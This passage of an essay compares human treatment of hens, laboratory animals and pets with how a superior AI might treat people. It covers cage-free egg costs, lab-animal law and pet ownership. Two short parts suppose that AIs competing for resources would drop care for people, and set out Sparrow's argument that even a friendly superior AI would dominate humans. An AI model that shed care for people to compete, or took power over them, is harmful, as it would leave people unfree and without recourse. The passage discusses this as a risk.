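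Caputo and colleagues interviewed the heads of seven American egg producers that together make up more than a quarter of the industry. In Michigan State University's *How will cage-free hens affect egg consumer choices?*, Caputo says that most of these companies see the issue from "both an economic as well as sentimental perspective". The sentiment may be as much about family firms as about hens, since she mentions it alongside the family stories they told. All seven said they would give up cages when their customers asked for it and committed to buying the eggs. One of them said, "We don't have a preference on the style of production." Three were already building cage-free houses, in each case for a customer.

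The president of the industry's main cooperative had recommended these seven people, and they had an interest in stressing the costs. But they also said that banks want proof of a long-term buyer before lending for a cage-free house, which would limit even a farmer who badly wanted to build one.

In *The cage-free egg sector*, a survey of Indian egg producers, farmers without cages named the hens' welfare as their main reason for going cage-free, followed by the growth of the cage-free market. They also liked the higher, steadier prices. Cages are expensive in India, and farmers who used them said that a cage-free farm was a lot cheaper to set up. American producers, by contrast, said that cage-free housing needs at least twice the capital of caged housing. So farmers' sympathy seems to have more influence where they can afford to act on it.

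Some farmers may also believe that cages are better for hens. The Belgian farmers rated cage-free housing as worse for hen health, and the death rates that Matthews and Sumner recorded support that rating. But a UC Davis summary of research on hen housing reports that cage-free hens had stronger bones, and some later research has found that deaths fall as farmers gain experience with cage-free systems. Believing that cages are better is convenient for a farmer who owns them, and the belief could arise in the same way as meat eaters' low opinion of the minds of the animals they eat.

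Hen housing has changed with laws and contracts rather than with farmers' sympathy. Caputo and colleagues put the cage-free share of American hens at 29.3% in 2023. The file name of a campaign group's copy of USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), dated 27 March, gives 46.4%. American egg farmers are unlikely to have become so much more sympathetic to hens in three years. Bird flu may account for some of the shift by killing more hens in one system than the other.

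I would not push this too far back in time.

Interviews with today's producers leave out the farmers who refused cages decades ago and went out of business, who may have cared most about their animals. The claim that farmers cared but could not afford to act on it when cages first spread therefore depends mostly on the cost figures.

An AI that cared about people could face the same pressure as farmers if it competed with other AIs and treating people well took resources it needed to compete. The less caring AIs would grow faster, and the caring one would have to copy them or lose influence. An AI with no rivals would not have this problem.

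### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that farms industrialized because shoppers wanted cheap food. In the consumer survey by Caputo and colleagues, the largest group, 55% of consumers, chose eggs mainly on price and did not distinguish between caged and cage-free. This explanation is hard to separate from the treadmill, because the early adopters of cages would have had few buyers if most shoppers had refused caged eggs.

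Subsidies are a weaker explanation for cages. Cheap grain makes eggs cheaper, since feed was 63% of the cost of a caged egg on the farm that Matthews and Sumner studied. But feed cost almost the same per dozen eggs in the aviary (43.6 cents) as in the conventional cages (42.5 cents), so a grain subsidy would do little to favour either system. It could still favour indoor farms over pasture. Cochrane came to think that payments to farmers would only push up the price of land, and the treadmill would continue.

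Levins puts more weight on the power of large companies. Processors and suppliers develop the new methods, promote them and keep much of the profit, while farmers compete with each other for what is left. In 2001 he wrote that agribusiness had almost eliminated independent poultry farming in the United States and was doing the same in pork. Under many contracts the company decides how the animals live, so the farmer's sympathy would be irrelevant even without the treadmill. Contracts can also help the animals. Caputo and colleagues found that the producers they surveyed were more willing to go cage-free under "cost-plus" contracts, in which the buyer covers the cost of production and adds a margin.

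Farmers' detachment from their animals looks more like a result of industrial farming than its original cause, because the large houses had to be built first. Wilkie's interviews suggest that distance weakens attachment. In the cost study, labour for the conventional house cost about $97,000 a year for nearly 200,000 hens, or roughly 50 cents a hen, which is too little for workers to get to know individual birds. The resulting detachment then seems to have helped keep industrial farming going.

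### Laws that apply to every seller

A law can relieve the pressure on farmers to adopt a cheaper method by preventing anyone from gaining an advantage with it. One American egg producer made this point about going cage-free, saying the industry could become more efficient at it "if everybody's operating under the same rules".

The European Union banned conventional cages from 1 January 2012. It still allowed enriched cages, which raised total costs by 13% in the American study, compared with 36% for the aviary. Researchers surveyed Belgian egg farmers two years before the ban and again in 2014. Costs had risen, profits had fallen and some farmers had left the business, according to a summary by Caputo and colleagues. The ban kept neighbours with conventional cages from undercutting farmers who had switched, but it provided no money for new buildings.

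A law also has to cover the eggs people buy, not just the farms in one place. California voted in 2008 to ban conventional cages from 2015. Sumner, Matthews and colleagues predicted in *The Economics of Regulations on Hen Housing in California* that the state would produce far fewer eggs and import far more from caged hens in other states, with little if any change in how the hens supplying Californians lived.

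California then passed a second law, AB 1437, which applied the space requirements to all eggs sold in the state. Estimates of its cost vary widely. Mullally and Lusk, whom Caputo and colleagues cite, found it raised egg prices by 9% and cost Californian consumers at least $25 million a year. Carter, Schaefer and Scheitrum estimated a national loss of $2.85 billion over three years, nearly 70% of it outside California.

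Proposition 12, which California's voters passed in 2018, goes further by banning the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, wherever the farm is. According to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, this includes confinement that stops an animal from lying down, standing up, stretching its limbs or turning around. Eggs from caged hens became illegal to sell in California in January 2022. According to a prediction by Oh and Vukina, the state's consumers would lose $72 million each year, which is less than $2 per resident, and its retailers would lose $23 million.

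### Voting for one egg and buying another

About 63% of California's voters, more than 7.5 million people, supported Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Yet when shoppers have a choice, many buy the cheaper eggs from caged hens, a pattern economists call the vote-buy gap. Egg producers tend to treat these purchases as people's real preference, and three of the seven interviewed said that consumers "vote with their wallet".

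People can vote for a ban and still buy caged eggs without contradicting themselves. A hen in the aviary produced about 24 dozen eggs a year. USDA (2025) recorded average advertised prices in August 2025 of $2.43 a dozen for conventional eggs and $2.96 for cage-free. At those prices, a person who eats 24 dozen eggs a year would pay about $13 more to keep one hen out of a cage. Under a ban, that person would pay roughly the same amount, but the law would cover every hen that supplies the state. Someone might reasonably be unwilling to pay $13 to protect one hen but willing to pay it as part of a law that protects millions.

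A less flattering explanation is that a single vote almost never decides a ballot, so people can express sympathy for hens by voting with almost no effect on what they pay for eggs. Some voters may also not have expected to pay more. In the national survey, consumers preferred subsidies and mandatory labels to laws about housing, and preferred a minimum cage size to a ban. Caputo and colleagues estimate that removing conventional eggs at unchanged prices would increase the share of consumers who choose not to buy eggs by 20 percentage points. Lusk (2018) says that rules that raise costs by more than shoppers will pay are essentially an "unfunded mandate" for producers and retailers.

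Retailers' pledges show what happens when a promise does not bind everyone. Walmart, Kroger and other large US chains promised to sell only cage-free eggs by about the start of 2026, which would have required roughly three quarters of the country's hens to be cage-free. A chain that stopped selling caged eggs early risked losing customers to competitors, and one producer said that retailers who tried it saw a significant drop in egg sales. Producers would not build cage-free hen houses without firm orders, and a new house takes two to three years. Producers in the survey expected the cage-free share of production to reach 51% by January 2026. The 46.4% figure from that March is close to their forecast and far below what the pledges required.

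### The dispute over state laws in 2026

The US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 after pork producers challenged it. The industry then turned to Congress. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from setting housing standards for livestock raised in other states. Farms with the cheapest methods could then sell in California again and undercut those that had changed, which would renew the pressure to cut costs.

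The House of Representatives put nearly identical wording into its 2026 farm bill. The Senate's June draft left it out, as Bridges (2026) reported in *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now*. The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected that draft in August by 11 votes to 10, according to Smith (2026) in *Prop 12 battle continues as farm bill stalls again*, but moved ahead with a bill in September. Animal Wellness Action's *Senate Agriculture Committee Moves Ahead with Partisan Farm Bill* (2026) says that this version also leaves state laws on farm animals alone but would subsidise mink farming. Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Support for Farm Bill 2.0* (2026) reported that pork producers supported the bill and kept pressing for a national answer to Proposition 12. Later in the year, Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announced the defeat of the Save Our Bacon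 Act.

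## Which species the laws on laboratory animals protect

Laws that protect laboratory animals raise the cost of research, much as cage bans raise the cost of eggs. Scientists have to pay for licences, inspections, better housing and pain relief. Most of these laws apply only to certain species. Some also rank the species they cover, so a scientist needs a stronger reason to use a monkey than a mouse.

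### How the United States left out rats and mice

The US Animal Welfare Act of 1966 covered six kinds of laboratory animal: dogs, cats, primates, rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs. In 1970 Congress extended it to any "warm-blooded animal" that the Secretary of Agriculture determined was being used for research, exhibition or as a pet. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which enforces the law, immediately interpreted this to exclude birds, rats and mice, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The Animal Welfare Act*.

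In 2000 the department settled a lawsuit from campaigners by agreeing to write rules for the excluded animals. Research organisations objected to the extra cost and paperwork. Much of the published account of what followed comes from these organisations' opponents, including *Congress delivers 9/11 to the Animal Welfare Act* (2002), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the department's budget, barred the department from spending money on the new rules. Just over a year later, Senator Jesse Helms proposed a late amendment to the 2002 Farm Bill to exclude the animals permanently.

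The Senate approved the exclusion of laboratory rats, mice and birds by voice vote and without debate, so no record shows who supported it, according to Discover's *Congress Suspends Animal Rights for Rats, Mice and Birds*. The House version of the farm bill contained no such exclusion, according to the Humane Society's *Amendment Could Deny Protections to Birds, Mice, and Rats* (2002), but the final law did. Animal People's *Farm Bill amended to remove lab rats, mice, & birds* (2002) reported that the exclusion affected more than 95% of warm-blooded animals in American laboratories.

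The exclusion depends on why the animal was bred. The Act covers a wild Norway rat trapped for a study, but not a laboratory rat of the same species. APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026), which compiles laboratories' reports for the 2025 fiscal year, lists only 38 Norway rats nationwide.

The Act now covers some birds, but not those bred for research. APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004) acknowledged that the agency's rules had excluded all birds, whereas Congress had excluded only those bred for research. APHIS did not issue standards for the other birds until 2023. Laboratories reported 60,984 birds for 2025, including more than 10,500 American goldfinches but only 52 domestic chickens. Most were evidently wild birds that scientists had caught.

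A separate federal policy protects many of the excluded animals by attaching conditions to research funding. Institutions that take money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must apply the policy to all live vertebrates. A committee at each institution reviews proposed experiments, and scientists have to minimise pain where the research allows it. The main penalty is loss of funding, and NIH, unlike the Department of Agriculture, does not routinely send inspectors. Neither system covers a company that takes no such money and uses only purpose-bred rats and mice, although many companies voluntarily seek private accreditation.

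### How many animals the American law leaves out

Laboratories reported 751,355 animals to APHIS for 2025. They used 629,974 of them and held the rest. No agency publishes a national count of the excluded rats and mice, so researchers have to estimate it.

Larry Carbone, an American veterinarian, published the best-known estimate in 2021: 111.5 million rats and mice a year. As Faunalytics' *Ghost Mice* explains, Carbone obtained records from 16 of the 30 institutions that receive the most NIH money, partly through freedom-of-information requests. Rats and mice made up about 99.3% of the mammals there. Carbone assumed that the same was true of all American laboratories, which had reported about 780,000 covered mammals in 2017–18. If *C* is the number of covered mammals and *s* is the share of all laboratory mammals that are rats and mice, then

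rats and mice = *C* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

If rats and mice make up 99.3% of laboratory mammals, they outnumber the mammals the Act covers by about 142 to 1, and the Act protects roughly 7 laboratory mammals in every 1,000.

The result is sensitive to *s*. If the true share were 98%, the total would fall to 38 million, and at 95% it would be 15 million. An unrepresentative sample could therefore produce a large error. In *#FactCheckNeeded*, Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021) objected that 16 facilities are less than 2% of the national total. That percentage understates how much of the research Carbone sampled, because these facilities are among the largest. But large universities breed a great many genetically altered mice, while companies that test drugs probably use relatively more dogs, monkeys and rabbits. The National Association for Biomedical Research called Carbone's total a huge overestimate,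 according to EARA's *US rodent numbers row*. Campaigners had also expected a much lower figure. The American Anti-Vivisection Society had extrapolated much lower estimates from European patterns, according to its *Over 110 Million Rats and Mice Used in U.S. Labs?* (2021).

British statistics offer a rough check on Carbone's total, because British law covers rats and mice. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) implies that they accounted for at least 94% of procedures on mammals. The same share in the United States would mean at least 12 million rats and mice. That figure is probably much too low, since the British statistics leave out many mice that laboratories breed but never use. So even if Carbone's total were several times too high, the Act would still exclude the great majority of laboratory mammals.

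### The wider European and British laws

The European Union's rules cover all live vertebrates other than humans. They also cover cephalopods, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, because these invertebrates are likely to feel pain, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2010/63*. The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* now covers the same groups. Mammals, birds and reptiles are protected from two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, and fish and amphibians from when they can feed independently. A scientist needs a licence for anything that may hurt a protected animal at least as much as a needle would.

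Both systems then rank the species they cover. Article 8 of *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) bars experiments on great apes, except under a safeguard clause for exceptional cases. A European Parliament summary gives two such cases: the survival of the species, and an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease. Scientists may use other primates only for certain purposes, and only if no other kind of animal would do.

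British law gives special protection to primates, dogs, cats and horses. A scientist who wants to use one of them must show that no other species is suitable. According to Speaking of Research's *Animal Research Regulations in the UK*, an 1876 law already gave cats, dogs and horses extra protection and required scientists to use another animal, such as a mouse, where they could.

Although experimental procedures of all kinds fell by 8% in Great Britain in 2025, those on specially protected species rose by 7%, to 17,317. Horses accounted for 12,101 of these, mostly because laboratories draw their blood to make products. There were 2,889 procedures on dogs, 2,236 on primates and 91 on cats.

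### Sentience, affection and cost

Legislators might choose which species to protect by the evidence that they are sentient (able to have feelings such as pain), by how much the public likes them, or by how easily researchers can do without them. Dogs would rank fairly high on both evidence of sentience and popularity, and fruit flies low on both, so these two reveal less than other species about which criterion legislators use.

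The sentience explanation fails most clearly for rats in the United States. PETA's *More Than 111 Million Mice and Rats Used Each Year* quotes Carbone as writing that rodents' capacity for significant pain and distress is "no longer contested". Congress protects hamsters and guinea pigs but not rats bred for research, although there is no good evidence that rats feel less. Laboratories use millions of purpose-bred rats and very few trapped ones, so cost can explain why trapped rats have more legal protection. Public affection cannot explain that, although it could explain why hamsters have more protection than laboratory rats.

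A bill in the US House of Representatives would extend the Animal Welfare Act to fish, reptiles, amphibians and cephalopods, according to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *Including reptiles and fish as animals under Animal Welfare Act*. The bill would still exclude purpose-bred rats and mice.

Cephalopods are the best example of sentience serving as a legal criterion, because they are only distantly related to humans and most are not cute. Octopuses are an imperfect test, since they attract more sympathy than their ancestry would predict, but few people campaign for squid. The Home Office's *Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2005* shows that British law then covered only one invertebrate species, the common octopus. The UK extended protection to all cephalopods when it adopted the EU rules in 2013. The change was easier to make because few laboratories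 used them.

Decapod crustaceans, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps, show how much legal protection can follow from evidence of sentience alone. The European Commission's 2008 draft of the directive would have covered them, but the final version did not. A later review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence of sentience in crabs and somewhat weaker evidence in other decapods. Parliament then included decapods in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, but it does not require researchers to get a licence for experiments on decapods.

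The 1986 Act does require licences, but it still excludes decapods. The Home Office asked for evidence about them in 2023, according to *Annual statistics for regulated scientific procedures performed on protected animals 2025* by Cefas, a government marine laboratory that sometimes studies them. The UK thus recognises crabs as sentient in a law that demands almost nothing of researchers, but not yet in the one that would affect their work, though the delay may simply be bureaucratic slowness.

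The evidence that great apes are sentient is strong, and so is public support for them. ALAW's *Enhancing the Protection of Animals* (2023) describes how citizens sent many petitions and letters about primates before the EU revised its rules. The European Parliament called for an end to the use of apes and wild-caught monkeys, and for a timetable to replace all primates. Legislators banned experiments on apes, which European laboratories had already stopped using, but set no end date for experiments on monkeys, which laboratories still used.

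The United States ended invasive chimpanzee research without a general ban. Senators and campaigners objected to a plan to return some retired chimpanzees to laboratories, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine to review the research. The institute concluded in 2011 that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, largely because scientists had other methods. NIH announced in 2013 that it would retire most of its chimpanzees, and in 2015 that it would retire the rest. Also in 2015, the Fish and Wildlife Service classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so harmful research on them generally required a permit.

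Sympathy helped start that review, but chimpanzees had been just as appealing in the 1980s, when laboratories were breeding them for AIDS research. The biggest change since then was that scientists needed them less. Monkeys are also appealing and clearly sentient, but companies still rely on them to test drugs. American laboratories reported 106,430 primates in 2025 and used 60,920 of them.

Affection seems to matter more for ranking species that already have protection. British law puts horses above pigs, though it is hard to find a difference in sentience that would justify this. American rules require exercise for dogs and attention to the psychological well-being of primates, but have no equivalent for hamsters. The 2025 reports to APHIS show large differences in pain among the six kinds of animal that the Act first covered.

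| Animal | Number used | Pain not minimised | Share of those used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 11,358 | 81 | 0.7% |
| Dogs | 37,583 | 628 | 1.7% |
| Primates | 60,920 | 1,020 | 1.7% |
| Rabbits | 99,264 | 2,369 | 2.4% |
| Guinea pigs | 110,210 | 20,347 | 18.5% |
| Hamsters | 61,443 | 15,849 | 25.8% |

These figures are weak evidence about sympathy, because scientists use the species for different things. Hamsters and guinea pigs are common in vaccine and infection studies, where painkillers can interfere with the results. Still, being cute evidently does little to keep hamsters out of such studies.

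Cost cannot be the whole explanation, since Europe protects rats and mice even though its scientists use them in huge numbers. History may explain part of the difference. British scientists have needed licences since 1876, so modern laboratories there developed under that system. American laboratories expanded while rats and mice were exempt, so they had something to lose if the exemption ended. Evidence of sentience seems to be enough to win protection when there are few obstacles, but not when a well-organised industry would have to change its practices.

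Such evidence might help humans less if they lived beside a superior AI. The legislators who protected squid already wanted to reduce suffering and had to give up very little to do it.

### Substitutes and the plans of 2025 and 2026

If researchers' needs limit how far the law protects animals, good substitutes for those animals should allow more protection. Possible substitutes include human cells, lab-grown miniature organs and computer models. British and American officials have recently announced plans to use more of these.

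The UK Government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) sorts animal tests into three "baskets" by how ready their substitutes are. The first contains tests with mature substitutes. One checks injectable medicines for contaminants by seeing whether rabbits develop a fever, and a test using human blood cells can now replace it. Another measures the strength of botulinum toxin by finding the dose that kills half of a group of up to 100 mice. The government aims to end nearly all of these mouse tests by the end of 2027. Mice have much less public support than dogs, but manufacturers have developed cell-based tests that can measure the toxin's strength instead.

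Dogs and primates are in the second basket, where substitutes still need work. The government nevertheless aims to cut their use by 2030, by at least 35% in dedicated studies of how drugs move through the body and by at least 50% in dedicated studies of heart safety. Dogs and primates together accounted for only about 0.4% of experimental procedures in 2025, so sympathy probably influenced the decision to target them, although monkeys are also expensive to use.

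The government will no longer license the forced swim test as a model of depression, even though no accepted non-animal method exists. In this test, a scientist puts a rat or mouse in water that it cannot escape and times how long it keeps swimming. The government cites the animal's distress and the test's limited relevance to human mental illness.

British politicians appeal to sympathy for animals. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, speaks of "our country of animal lovers" in DevelopmentAid's *UK unveils roadmap to phase out animal testing with alternatives*. Campaigners named their proposed ten-year phase-out of animal testing Herbie's Law, after a beagle that a laboratory had bred but not used, according to Animal Free Research UK's *Supporting Herbie's Law* (2025). In June 2026, after a former laboratory worker released footage of toxicity tests, MPs tabled a motion urging the government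 to carry out its phase-out plan. The motion, UK Parliament's *Toxicity testing on animals* (2026), attracted 45 signatures.

American officials have put more emphasis on better medicine. On 21 September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug rules. The new rule does not prohibit animal studies. The FDA (2026) said that other methods "may better predict how medicines will actually affect people". Etzel (2026), in *Trump health agencies fast-track end to animal testing*, likewise describes the aim as boosting American biomedical innovation. On the same day NIH announced new funding, including more than $88 million for infrastructure. Rise for Animals (2026), in *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?*, objects that nobody will know whether animal use falls unless the government tracks it. Reports under the Animal Welfare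 Act cannot show whether total use has fallen, because the Act excludes most laboratory rodents.

Officials' stated motives are weak evidence, since a minister who wants economic growth may still mention animals to please voters. The timing of changes is more informative. British law has favoured dogs since 1876, but the new targets came only after cell-based methods and AI had improved. The UK's 1998 ban on testing cosmetics on animals also came after some substitutes had become available, and most cosmetic ingredients already had good safety records. The availability of substitutes therefore seems to determine when a test can end, though sympathy has more influence on which animals get priority.

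Sympathy also helps produce substitutes for animals. The UK's national centre for replacing and reducing animal use, the NC3Rs, has funded nearly 550 projects and early-career awards since 2004, almost three-quarters of them focused on replacing animals. In November 2026 the NC3Rs (2026) announced that it would lead a new centre to check whether substitutes are reliable enough for regulators.

It is too early to say how many animals these plans will spare. Some academics called the British targets unrealistic and arbitrary, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn* (2025). Sarah Bailey, a neuropharmacologist who mostly supports the plan, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that animal research will continue because "the alternatives are just not available". Campaigners want faster change, and Cruelty Free International called the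 first eight months of progress "minimal and fragmented" in *Our analysis shows that new PM has opportunity to seize initiative* (2026). In the United States, experts saw early results from the FDA's 2025 plan but expected that it would be hard to expand the plan and get other countries to accept the new methods, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026).

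Some British substitutes for protected animals are also animals. The UK Government defines an alternative method as one that uses no protected animals, or fewer of them. The law does not protect fish until they can feed themselves, so a laboratory can replace a test that kills adult fish with one that kills embryos. Researchers are also considering replacing rodents with fruit flies in antidepressant research. If Parliament protected either group, experiments on it would be regulated as animal experiments.

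## Pets: care combined with total control

The law limits what scientists may do to a dog, but pet owners spend large sums on dogs voluntarily. Americans spent $158 billion on pets in 2025, according to the American Pet Products Association's *U.S. Pet Industry Reaches $158 Billion in 2025* (2026). About 95 million households had a pet, so they spent roughly $1,660 each on average. By comparison, keeping one hen out of a cage for a year costs a shopper about $13 more. Americans spend as much on pets in five days as Guenard and colleagues' worldwide sample of conservation projects received in 25 years.

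PET worldwide's *The US pet food industry is growing steadily* (2026) divides the total into $68.3 billion for food, $41 billion for veterinary care, $34.4 billion for supplies and medical products, and $14.3 billion for everything else. Fortune (2026) describes a New Yorker, Matthew Joseph, who paid $11,000 for spleen surgery on his dog Frankie, who is now 14. A puppy would have kept him company for longer and for much less money. Joseph evidently wanted this particular dog to live, and such attachment protects an animal even when replacing it would be cheaper.

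Pets also have some legal protection from their owners. Every US state treats some forms of animal cruelty as a felony. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires anyone responsible for an animal to meet its basic needs, and the maximum sentence for cruelty rose to five years in prison in 2021. These laws cover other animals too, but many US states exempt ordinary farming practices.

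### What owners decide

Owners decide whether a pet breeds, what it eats, when it goes outside, whether it meets others of its species and, often, when it dies. Much of this control is recent. Rowan and Kartal (2018) report in *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America* that 10.9% of licensed dogs in Los Angeles were sterilized in 1971. The share reached 50% within a few years and is now close to 100%. In the early 1970s about a quarter of American dogs roamed the streets, and today very few do.

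San Diego Humane Society's *Asilomar Accord Statistics* (2025) records 3,529 animals whose owners brought them in for euthanasia in one year, more than 9% of all the animals the shelter received. The shelter classed them as unhealthy, so death may have been the kindest option for most of them. But their owners made the decision, and in most countries nobody is allowed to make that decision for a competent adult.

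The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection* (1984) that affection and control normally go together. In his account, domination produces a victim if there is no affection and a pet if there is. He used the word "pet" very broadly. According to Kirkus Reviews (1984), his examples include potted plants, zoo animals, slaves, court dwarfs and children. The review quotes his description of a pet as "a diminished being" that mainly serves its owner's vanity and pleasure. The shop Surprise Castle's description of the book also mentions a variety of goldfish with bulging eyes that don't work properly.

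The Kirkus reviewer thought Tuan was too quick to see selfishness in nearly every use of power. Frankie's surgery supports that objection, since it doesn't seem to have served anyone's vanity. A weaker version of Tuan's claim is more plausible: people who grow fonder of an animal don't usually give up control over it. As Americans confined and sterilized more of their dogs, they also brought them indoors and came to treat them as family. In polls that Rowan and Kartal cite, the share of owners who called their pets family members rose from 88% in 2007 to 95% in 2015. No survey measured attachment in the 1970s, so the evidence for the longer trend is indirect, such as spending.

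Owners have good reasons for some of this control. A fenced-in dog is safer from cars, and sterilization prevents unwanted puppies. Control is harder to justify when an owner's wishes conflict with the animal's interests.

### Breeding for looks

Pugs and bulldogs have flat faces because breeders selected for them, and the shape causes serious health problems. Their skulls are much shorter than other dogs', but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match and partly blocks the airway. *'Teleonomes in Tatters'* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of it from British veterinary records. Among dogs referred for airway surgery, 88% had severe trouble exercising, starting at about 13 months old on average, and 56% had significant sleep problems. Some slept sitting up or with an object in the mouth to keep the airway open.

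Dogs referred for surgery are the worst cases, but studies of wider groups also find harm. In one test of how dogs cope with heat, researchers had to withdraw 5 of 52 flat-faced dogs because they were struggling to breathe, but none of the 53 other dogs. A pug's odds of having a corneal ulcer are about 19 times those of a crossbred dog. Many bulldogs cannot give birth naturally and need a caesarean section. However, of the 30 most common disorders in one study, flat-faced dogs had higher odds of eight, lower odds of two and similar odds of the other 20.

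Estimates of how long French Bulldogs live vary widely. Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, put life expectancy at birth at 4.5 years. The survey *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany* found 8.3 years, and McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, found 9.8.

The lowest estimate is probably misleading, because it came only from dogs that had died and French Bulldogs had recently become very popular. If most dogs of a breed were born in the last five years, most of its deaths so far must have come before the age of five, even if the rest live to ten. McMillan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including 300,000 living dogs among the 584,734 they studied. They still found that French Bulldogs died at about 2.2 times the rate of crossbred dogs.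 Median survival was 11.2 years for flat-faced purebreds and 12.8 for purebreds with medium-length muzzles.

Purebred dogs as a whole lived longer than crossbreds (12.7 years versus 12.0). The problem is therefore more that people breed some dogs for harmful shapes than that they control dogs' breeding.

Buyers keep choosing these shapes. French Bulldogs were the most common breed among British dogs under a year old in 2019, making up 7%. Some owners want a dog that needs little exercise. Flat-faced dogs also make more eye contact with people and are better at following a pointing finger. People find their baby-like faces cute, and breeding for that appeal helps make the dogs ill. Many owners love their dogs and pay for the surgery.

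Dog breeders warned in the early 1900s that the bulldog's exaggerated features produced "cripples and deformities". In November 2025 a group of British MPs and peers launched the Innate Health Assessment, ten yes-or-no questions about whether a dog can do basic things such as breathe quietly at rest. It applies to any breed, so breeders could not avoid it by renaming a breed.

### Depending on one owner

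A pet's care usually depends on one person or household, who may die, move, run out of money or lose interest. The ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* estimates that American shelters and rescue groups took in 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2025. About 59% were strays, and owners had given up another 30%, or 1.7 million. Those surrenders equal about 1.4 animals for every 100 homes with a dog or cat, counting homes with both twice. The risk to each animal is lower because many homes have several pets, but counting abandoned pets that arrive as strays would raise it.

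People adopted 4.2 million shelter animals that year, and shelters euthanized about 597,000, roughly a tenth of the number taken in. The ASPCA reports that the euthanasia rate fell from 10% in 2019 to 8% in 2025, so it evidently calculates the rate differently. Best Friends Animal Society's *2025 National Shelter Data Report* gives a much lower figure of 396,000 animals "killed". Much of the gap arises because the group wants every shelter to save at least 90% of its animals and counts only the deaths beyond the remaining 10%. Its own data imply that about 820,000 animals did not leave alive. That is close to the 757,000 "non-live outcomes", a category wider than euthanasia, in ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026).

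All these figures are far below those of the 1970s. In 1973 the Humane Society of the United States estimated that shelters killed 13.5 million dogs and cats a year, or 64 for every 1,000 people. The rate is now below 2 per 1,000. The early estimate is rough, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to erase the decline. Rowan and Kartal report that most shelters in the early 1970s killed over 90% of the animals they received, and that by the early 1980s the national total had fallen to between 7.6 and 10 million. *Trends in Intake and Outcome Data From U.S. Animal Shelters* found a 56% fall between 2016 and 2020 in a sample of 1,373 shelters, although the pandemic affected the 2020 figures.

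Until about 2010, shelter killings fell mainly because fewer animals came in. Rowan and Kartal give much of the credit to sterilization and to owners confining their dogs and putting identification on them. Many local governments also charged more to license an unsterilized pet. Rising adoptions have helped since then. Nobody ran a controlled study, so the causes remain partly guesswork. But if Rowan and Kartal are right, tighter control over pets' movement and reproduction saved millions of them from being killed, even as the number of pets doubled.

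The risk to a pet also depends on where its owner lives. North Carolina's shelters killed about 2.5% of the state's pet dogs in 2013, while New Hampshire's killed 0.16% in 2012. But limits on euthanasia can lead to longer stays and more crowding, according to *Welfare Under Transient Pressure*, a 2026 paper on shelter dogs. Large dogs in particular now wait longer for a home than they did five years ago.

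Even when an owner's affection is constant, a pet's care depends on what the owner can afford, and the pet cannot look for a richer one. Prices for pet services, including vets, rose 5.1% in the year to February 2026, against 2.4% for consumer prices overall, according to Fortune. In the trade association's survey, 22% of owners had cut spending on their pets in 2025.

### Pets as property

In most legal systems a pet is property. Its owner can sell it, give it away or have it sterilized. Cruelty laws restrict the owner but give the animal little say over its own life. The British Act that requires owners to meet an animal's needs also permits them to have it killed humanely, so an owner who is tired of a healthy dog can legally ask a vet to put it down, though the vet can refuse.

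In a 2023 case described by McGreevy and colleagues, a New South Wales tribunal decided that an English Bulldog puppy with a severely blocked airway and an underdeveloped windpipe failed the "acceptable quality" test in Australian consumer law. The decision could benefit dogs by discouraging breeders from producing more with these defects. But the right to a healthy dog belonged to the buyer, as it would with any faulty product, and the puppy had no legal claim of its own to be able to breathe properly.

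Some laws have moved away from this approach. Since 2017 Alaska has required judges to consider a pet's wellbeing when divorcing spouses both want to keep it. New South Wales requires breeding dogs to be fit and healthy when they mate.

### Why a kind master is still a master

Sparrow's paper begins with Minsky's remark about pets and argues that people should not want to be AI's pets, even if it treats them well. It draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party. Republicans think people need more to be free than having nobody stop them from doing what they want, which is the more familiar standard. By that standard, a slave whose owner happens never to give orders would count as free.

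Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other understands them. A government can tax people without dominating them, provided they can contest the tax and remove the government. But a rider who lets a horse wander wherever it likes still dominates it, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

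Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free, and nobody is free while another party dominates them.
2. A party dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will and they have no effective way to stop it.
3. A superior AI would have this power over people, however friendly it was.
4. People living beside a friendly superior AI would therefore be unfree, which is a strong reason not to build one.

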